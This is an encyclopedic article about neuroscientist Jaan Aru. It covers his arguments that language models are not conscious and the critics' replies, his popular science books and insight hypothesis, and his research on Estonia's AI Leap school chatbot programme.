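**Life.** An organism must constantly maintain itself. If its cells stop turning nutrients into usable energy, they die, its organs fail, and the organism dies. Aru and his co-authors call this having "skin in the game". A chatbot might produce a plea not to be shut down, but in their view a shutdown has no real consequence for the software. They conclude that language models cannot suffer in a way that should concern society, and that fines or prison would mean nothing to the models.

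This is still largely true of the AI agents of 2026. A developer can stop an agent, save its state and restart it later on another machine. Engineers could raise the stakes by permanently deleting an agent if it failed, but this would threaten only the program as a whole, whereas in an organism every cell also has to keep itself alive.

The difference between brains and AI systems is clear, but whether it matters for consciousness is disputed. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* makes the functionalist point that a simulated process can differ physically from a biological one and still perform a similar function. The 2023 paper, by contrast, suggested that consciousness might be like cell respiration. A computer can describe respiration, but only real molecules can release the energy that a cell needs. On this view, AI developers may have left consciousness out by copying only the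 network level of the brain.

They presented this as a possibility and did not claim that only living things can be conscious, or even that software never could be. They also admitted that nobody knows whether consciousness arises from the interactions between neurons or also needs the processes inside them. The argument about life is therefore too tentative to support their firm conclusion that language models "are not conscious".

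### Biological computationalism

Aru and Borjan Milinkovic, a neuroscientist at Paris-Saclay University, tried to strengthen this argument in a paper published at the end of 2025 in *Neuroscience & Biobehavioral Reviews*. They call their view biological computationalism, which holds that the brain does compute, but in a way that digital computers do not.

Programmers can write software without knowing which chip will run it, because a standard set of instructions separates the program from the circuits. Milinkovic and Aru argue that the brain has no such dividing line. They summarised their theory in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026), where they gave biological computation three properties:

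- It is hybrid. A neuron either fires a pulse or does not, which resembles a digital signal. But the pulse arises from voltages and chemical concentrations that vary continuously, and it changes them in turn.
- It is scale-inseparable. Events in ion channels, dendrites, circuits and the whole brain affect one another so closely that changing the material changes the computation.
- It is metabolically grounded. The brain has little energy to spend, and this limit shapes how it learns and what it can represent.

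The brain runs on about 20 watts, according to Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism*. In Milinkovic and Aru's talk *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, Milinkovic gave examples of how this limit shapes the brain. Some neurons never fire pulses and instead pass on smoothly varying voltages, which can carry more information per second while using less energy. Others save energy on each pulse by adjusting their potassium channels instead of adding sodium channels to fire faster. He called the third property "dynamico-structural co-determination", meaning that the brain's activity and its physical structure keep shaping each other, and he attributed this to the shortage of energy.

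The paper's slogan is that in the brain "the substrate is the algorithm". When the podcast's host asked Aru to explain it, he gave an example from biology. Scientists can describe DNA copying as rules for matching letters, but nobody can build a cell from those rules, because part of the procedure lies in how the molecules fit together. Similarly, he suggested, the brain's material constrains what it can compute so much that the material and the computation become inseparable.

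Milinkovic and his colleagues have looked for signs of this in brain activity. They measured how closely fine-grained activity and larger patterns depend on each other, and found more dependence in people who were awake than in people who were in deep sleep or anaesthetised with propofol or xenon. Ketamine sometimes left the dependence unchanged or raised it. The dependence was lower in REM sleep than in wakefulness, which raises the same problem about dreams that dendritic integration theory faces. The measurements compare patterns of different sizes within the brain, so they cannot show whether a digital copy of those patterns would lack experience.

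### Why the theory allows for conscious machines

Biological computationalism does not limit consciousness to carbon-based life. Its three conditions concern how a system computes, and a new kind of hardware might meet them. Milinkovic mentioned brain-like chips and devices that compute with fluids or fields. He also described the conditions as necessary at best, so a machine that met all of them might still not be conscious.

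This is a change from Aru's 2024 essay, in which he hoped scientists would increasingly see consciousness as directly connected with being alive. Even then, he wanted a computational account of why life mattered. With Milinkovic, he has returned to his 2020 assumption that consciousness may be a computation, but he has kept his later doubt that it is software. He can hold both views because he no longer thinks every computation can move freely from one material to another.

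Aru presents the theory as a middle way between functionalism and biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on the particular powers of living matter. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, a well-known sceptic on the biological side, argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. Aru said on the podcast that biological naturalism is wrong because people could, in principle, build conscious machines one day. His view may be closer to Seth's than he suggests, since Dror, Bergerbest and Salti, in the 2026 version of *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness*, read Seth as allowing for conscious artefacts if they are sufficiently life-like.

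| View | Could an ordinary computer be conscious? | Could any machine be conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| Computational functionalism | Yes, with the right program | Yes |
| Biological computationalism | Probably not | Yes, if it computes as living tissue does |
| Seth's biological naturalism | Probably not | Perhaps, if it is life-like enough |

### Are the three properties needed for experience?

Dror and colleagues object that Milinkovic and Aru have not established why hybrid, inseparable and energy-limited computation should be part of what consciousness is. Brains may well compute this way without consciousness depending on it, since these could be accidental features of the only conscious systems we know. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind and several universities, raises the same challenge for all theories that tie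 consciousness to the workings of organisms, because such features may just reflect how consciousness happened to evolve.

Milinkovic and Aru offer a partial answer, suggesting that their kind of computation might explain features of experience such as its unity and its continuity over time. In his talk, Milinkovic added that a subject needs a boundary between itself and the world, and that continuous processes may help an organism register it. Some electric fish, for example, send out a pulse and sense how their surroundings distort the resulting field, which helps them distinguish themselves from their environment. But a robot's software can also identify which changes in its camera image come from its own movements. The fish example shows that a continuous field is useful for this task, but the theory requires continuous processes to be necessary for experience.

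Ma and Kanai defend functionalism against a related objection, that a computation exists only in an observer's interpretation. People decide which voltage counts as a 1, but whether that voltage opens a gate and changes what the circuit does next is a physical fact. A running program is therefore a real process with causes and effects, which Aru's description of an artificial neuron as just "a piece of code" overlooks. Ma and Kanai do agree with Aru that a simulation can copy a process at one level and still lack the causal organisation that matters.

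Other critics think biological computationalism is too permissive about machine consciousness. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that copying a biological mechanism would not give a system the metabolic grounding that consciousness requires. Even real neurons wired into a computer would not be enough if they were no longer part of a self-maintaining organism.

### "Near zero"

On the podcast, Aru put the probability that large language models are conscious at "near zero". He first said zero, then corrected himself and explained that he exaggerates because others exaggerate in the opposite direction. His main reason was the complexity of the brain. A single neuron contains billions of biochemical processes, and a molecular event can affect a network and then behaviour, which in turn changes the molecules. Making an artificial network larger adds only to the network level. He also argued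 that intelligence and consciousness are different things, so better performance is not evidence of consciousness.

The estimate depends on how sure he can be that the network level is not enough. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the right network-level organisation produces consciousness, and a 10 per cent chance that today's models have it. The overall chance that they are conscious is then 2 per cent, even if every other way for them to be conscious is ruled out. A much lower estimate requires more confidence about one of these points than the 2023 paper expressed about the first.

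Chandaria and colleagues did a more elaborate calculation of this kind. For current language models, their illustrative probabilities of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how they read the evidence and which level of description they assumed matters. They stress that these figures show how much the answer depends on assumptions and are not an established range of probabilities. They also warn that wrongly denying consciousness to AI could be very harmful, since people can copy such systems and run them at high speed.

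Aru thinks that many people take AI consciousness seriously because they know too little about the brain. He also said that some of the discussion of AI welfare is not really honest, because a fashionable topic brings invitations from companies and high salaries. Ignorance of the brain cannot explain all the disagreement, since the neuroscientists Seth and Chris Frith co-wrote *From cacophony to hierarchy*. People's motives also do not show whether their arguments are sound.

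In writing, Aru is more cautious. The summary that Research in Estonia published in March 2026, a month after the podcast, says only that scaling up digital AI may not be enough if consciousness depends on biological computation. On the podcast, too, he called his ideas about interacting scales speculation. A colleague had asked him why consciousness seems so separate from everything else in the brain if all the brain's processes are entangled, and he admitted that he had no good answer yet.

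Aru and Milinkovic now want to express biological computationalism mathematically. They take integrated information theory as their example, which puts a number on how unified a system is. Chandaria and colleagues describe a case in which a network of four units scores about 391 on this measure, while a computer of 117 units that produces the same outputs scores less than 6. Aru does not accept all of integrated information theory, but he thinks consciousness science needs equally precise rivals to it. Biological computationalism does not yet have a similar measure for comparing a brain with a machine.

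## Creativity, popular science and AI in schools, 2012–2026

Aru thinks AI is not conscious, but he worries about its effects on its users. He has raised this worry mainly in Estonian, as part of a second career in popular science that began well before ChatGPT.

Aru writes on his website that he has been communicating science since 2012, and he lists three TEDx talks there, on consciousness, sleep, and creativity in education. According to the University of Tartu, he gave more than 300 talks in the five years before his 2025 academy nomination, many in small towns and villages. His audiences ranged from kindergarten children to pensioners, and he went on television entertainment shows to reach people who do not usually follow science. He also checked the science in more than fifteen books, including the Estonian edition of Matthew Walker's *Why We Sleep*.

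### Books and a "boredom cave"

His first popular book, *Ajust ja arust* ("On the Brain and the Mind"), came out in March 2017. The title plays on his surname, which means "mind" or "reason" in Estonian and is also part of "tehisaru" ("artificial mind"), the word for AI. In it Aru explains how the brain works and learns, for readers who know nothing about the subject. In *Loovusest ja logelemisest* ("On Creativity and Idling") he treats idle time as part of creative work. Both books spent months on the bestseller lists, and in 2022 the Estonian bookselling chains Apollo and Rahva Raamat each chose the latter as the year's best non-fiction book.

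He then wrote *Osav aju* (*Brilliant Brain*, 2025) for children aged eight and over. According to the Estonian Children's Literature Centre, Aru tells children not to worry about who has the fanciest smartphone, because gadgets break or go out of fashion while a well-trained brain lasts for life.

*Osav aju* inspired a permanent display at the University of Tartu Museum called the Brain Freedom Lab, which was open by 1 November 2026. Museum staff explained in the teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht (2026) that they had wanted to renew their "Mad Scientist's cabinet" and liked the book's main idea, that everyone has the superpower to learn. According to Daily Baltic's *Tartu museum opens brain exhibition inspired by Jaan Aru's book* (2026), children guess the weight of objects before measuring them, build their ideal day out of blocks, and can sit in a "boredom cave" with nothing to do. The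 block activity illustrates the "freedom" in the lab's name. A child who would not plan to spend three hours on a smartphone tomorrow, but does so anyway, has not made an entirely free choice.

According to the museum, Aru's new book is called *Aju vabadus* ("Freedom of the Brain"). The museum did not say whether it was already on sale, or whether it was the book about AI that the university had announced for early 2026.

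### Where new ideas might come from

Aru's advice to be idle is related to a hypothesis about the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation. He published the hypothesis in 2023 in "Mental navigation and the neural mechanisms of insight", written with Drüke, Pikamäe and Larkum, in whose Berlin laboratory he had worked. They wanted to explain why the solution to a problem can come suddenly after a long period without progress.

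They start from the idea that people create new ideas by combining pieces of knowledge they already have. Velcro, for instance, joined an observation about burrs in a dog's fur to the problem of fastening clothes. The hypothesis describes how the brain might find such a combination:

1. The brain stores knowledge somewhat like a map, and thinking resembles moving around on it.
2. When a person rests or lets the mind wander, the hippocampus produces sharp-wave ripples. In these short bursts of activity it can combine pieces of knowledge.
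3. If a combination fits the problem, a rapid change in the connections between cells fixes it in place, and the person has a sudden insight.

The last step draws on research in rats and mice. A place cell in the hippocampus fires when the animal is at a particular spot, and it can start doing so abruptly, sometimes after a single visit. Aru and his co-authors suggested that insights are sudden for the same reason.

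Ripples and place cells are well established, but their role in human insight is a conjecture, and the 2023 article contains no new experiment to test it. Rest may also help by giving people time to forget a wrong approach, which is a simpler explanation. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could record activity in the hippocampus while people work on puzzles and check whether it combines the relevant pieces shortly before the solution comes.

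In 2022, Aru and the psychologist Dmitri Rozgonjuk made a related argument about smartphones in "The effect of smartphone use on mental effort, learning, and creativity". Hard thinking is often unpleasant, and a phone always offers something easier. A student who reaches for it whenever a maths problem becomes difficult gets less practice at working through difficulty. If the hypothesis about insight is right, people could also have fewer ideas, because phones fill the idle moments in which their minds would have wandered.

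This article was also theoretical. A link between heavy phone use and poor concentration does not show which causes the other, because people who dislike mental effort may use their phones more. A good test would be to change people's phone habits for several weeks and then measure how willing they are to do demanding work.

### The effort that AI can spare

In "Artificial intelligence and the internal processes of creativity" (2025), Aru accepted that AI can produce work similar to that of creative people. But he argued that the internal process is different, because human creativity involves particular brain mechanisms and the experience of creating something. He also warned that AI could harm the creative process in people by weakening their skills and their ability to connect what they know, and by reducing the variety of their ideas.

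The warning follows from the view that ideas are recombined knowledge. A student who asks a chatbot for an essay may hand in a better one but gains less new knowledge to combine later. The inference is plausible, but the paper is again theoretical and has no data on students who use AI for years.

A year earlier, in *Tehisaru hariduses* (Aru, 2024), a talk prepared for an education commission, Aru had asked what schools should want from AI. He described software that raises scores by giving each pupil a personal path through the material, but he questioned whether higher scores were the goal. He also saw possibilities in AI, and cited the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who reported in 1984 that pupils with a personal tutor did far better than pupils in an ordinary class. A chatbot can offer some of this tutoring to everyone. A student who does not understand derivatives can ask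 for an explanation, and then for a simpler one.

In "AI and personalized learning" (2025), Kristjan-Julius Laak and Aru compared AI-based learning systems with the goals in the OECD's Learning Compass 2030 framework. These systems can improve performance in a subject, but Laak and Aru found that they often neglect other goals, such as students' ability to direct their own learning. They proposed a mixed model in which students use AI and also work together, guided by a teacher.

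### AI Leap: the plan and the numbers

Estonia's AI Leap programme (TI-Hüpe) gave Aru a chance to study these questions on a national scale. It gives secondary-school students and their teachers AI learning tools and trains the teachers to use them. The University of Tartu describes Aru as the head of the programme's research.

The programme's director, Visak (2026), names President Alar Karis as its initiator and patron. *Estonia* (2025), from Eurydice, the European network for information on education systems, also credits the president's digital advisory board, the education ministry, and technology entrepreneurs including founders of Skype and Wise. The state and private donors each pay half the cost. The programme's name recalls the Tiger Leap, which brought new technology to Estonian schools almost thirty years earlier.

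In *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*, the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research planned for AI Leap to include 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 and 3,000 teachers in its first year. AI Leap later raised the planned number of teachers to 4,700. The programme had met both targets by March 2026, according to figures in GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*.

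| | Plan for the first year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Students in the programme | 20,000 | About 20,000 |
| Teachers in the programme | 3,000, later 4,700 | About 4,900 |
| Learning app for students | Autumn 2025 | Late January 2026 |

Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports that 7,700 students had activated accounts by March 2026 and that just under half of them used the app each week. Those weekly users were fewer than one in five of the 20,000 students in the programme. According to Fintech Baltic, the education minister, Kristina Kallas, told Politico in May that about half of the students were using the app and that the others would join over the summer.

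AI Leap originally planned to add 38,000 students, from vocational schools and the new tenth grade, and 2,000 teachers in 2026. That autumn it expanded to vocational schools and also to basic schools, which teach younger pupils. Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) reports that basic-school pupils cannot use the app yet and the programme is concentrating on training their teachers. Some people consider this too hesitant, and Visak acknowledges that these pupils already use AI on a massive scale.

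### A tutor that asks before it answers

The app runs on a model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, but its developers wanted it to behave differently from an ordinary chatbot. In an example from the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*, when a student asks about the chemical properties of metals, the app first asks what the student already knows, or whether they can think of a metal that reacts easily.

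This design responds to Aru's worry that ready-made answers remove the effort from learning. To answer the question, the student has to recall something and try to connect it with the new material. The app can then fit its explanation to what the student has misunderstood.

A tutor that requires effort has to compete with less demanding chatbots. Before the launch, ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation* reported that students did not want to use the app, and that the law did not yet allow it in schools. The roughly 900 students who then tested it between October and December 2025 responded more favourably. They liked being asked questions and valued the promise that their conversations would not be used to train the model. Still, students who approve of the tutor may use another chatbot when a deadline is close. The modest weekly use in March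 suggests that this is a real difficulty, although the app had been available to everyone for less than two months.

### Measuring whether students learn

Aru was scheduled to present the programme's impact study to a commission on AI and the brain in October 2025, according to Eesti Teaduste Akadeemia's *Tehisaru ja aju komisjon koosoleku protokoll nr 3* (2025). The University of Tartu has also worked with Stanford University and OpenAI on the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, a method for following students over time.

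The partners wanted to measure more than exam results. TechDefused's *OpenAI launches framework to track how AI affects student learning over time* explains that existing studies show how students do on a single exam but not how AI changes the way they learn. A student might pass this month's test with a chatbot's help but be worse at studying alone next year. Digital Watch's *OpenAI tracks how AI shapes student performance over time* lists motivation and metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, among the things researchers want to track.

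Even with good measures, the effect of the app will be difficult to isolate because schools join voluntarily and students decide how much to use it. Keen users probably differ from the rest in motivation and ability. Research in Estonia's *Frequent use of artificial intelligence may hinder students' academic performance* (2025) describes a study of 231 students by two other Tartu researchers that illustrates the problem. As with smartphones, frequent use may lead to weak results, but struggling students may also turn to AI more often. The strongest evidence would come from giving some randomly chosen classes the app earlier than others.

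The independence of the research is also open to question, because OpenAI supplies the model and helped develop the method for measuring its effects, while Estonian universities both help develop the programme and study it. An evaluation by researchers with no part in AI Leap would be more convincing, though these ties do not make the existing findings wrong.

The first year's evidence was about how much AI was used, and Apolitical states that the effects on learning were not yet known. Teachers have changed their habits, however. Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which 90 per cent of upper-secondary students had used AI for learning, while 47 per cent of teachers, asked ten months later, had never used it in their work. In spring 2026, 95 per cent of nearly 800 teachers in an AI Leap survey used AI. These teachers were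 in the programme, so the two teacher figures are not directly comparable, and neither shows whether pupils learned more.

### Supporters and critics

Supporters of AI Leap point out that students use AI anyway. Anneli Entson, who heads a vocational school in Pärnu, told Õpetajate Leht that teachers must therefore know how to use it at least as well as their students, but that nobody should force it on them. Linnar Viik, one of the programme's initiators, argues that jobs will go to the people who use AI better.

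Critics tend to question how much AI belongs in a school day. The Estonian Human Development Report (2026) argues in one chapter that students should use AI for only part of their study time, and not during the time they have with other people. It also notes that learners often judge a method by how easy it feels. This is a serious problem for any programme that relies on students' opinions, since a chatbot that makes work easier may seem to teach them more than it does.

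Students also have doubts about AI. AI Leap held discussions with 950 of them in 18 schools in spring 2026, and they most often said that AI cannot replace teachers and classmates, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid* (2026). In Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026), a participant in the student programme who initially distrusted AI describes 33 interviews with students and teachers at five schools. The biggest surprise was the gap between schools, some of which struggled even to create accounts. AI Leap has nine regional managers, partly to keep smaller places from falling behind, according to Euronews (2026).

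The most thorough criticism came from a review that the AI Leap Foundation commissioned. Ethicists at the University of Tartu and outside experts worked on it from January to June 2026, and AI Leap lists the 12 risks they identified. Students might cheat more or withdraw from other people, and teachers might lose authority or tire of constant change. A foreign company could raise its prices, or its model could convey values at odds with Estonia's. The reviewers stressed that these harms may never happen. They concluded that AI could greatly strengthen Estonian education as long as educational goals guide the technology, a position close to the one Laak and Aru had taken.

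### Prizes and the academy

Aru received Estonia's national prize for popularising science in 2016, 2021 and 2024. He also won the president's Young Scientist Prize in 2019 and the National Science Prize in 2024, according to the e-Governance Conference's *Dr. Jaan Aru* (2024).

The 2024 prize was in the exact sciences, for a series of works on the similarities and differences between the mind and AI systems. In his prize essay, Aru wrote that in 2017 he could not have predicted what he would win it for, because his recent work depended on two surprises: the Berlin discovery about brain cells and the sudden progress of AI. In *Ajuteaduse ja tehisaru sünergia*, Vasar and Aru (2025) explained to general readers how discoveries about the brain have improved AI and how AI helps neuroscientists find patterns in their data.

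In 2025 the university's Institute of Computer Science nominated Aru for the Estonian Academy of Sciences seat in AI. The institute argued that Estonia cannot compete with Google or OpenAI in building large systems, but could use knowledge of the brain to design AI that supports human thinking. The academy elected another Tartu computer scientist, Meelis Kull. Kull leads the Estonian Centre of Excellence in AI, a seven-million-euro project in which Aru's group studies AI in education.
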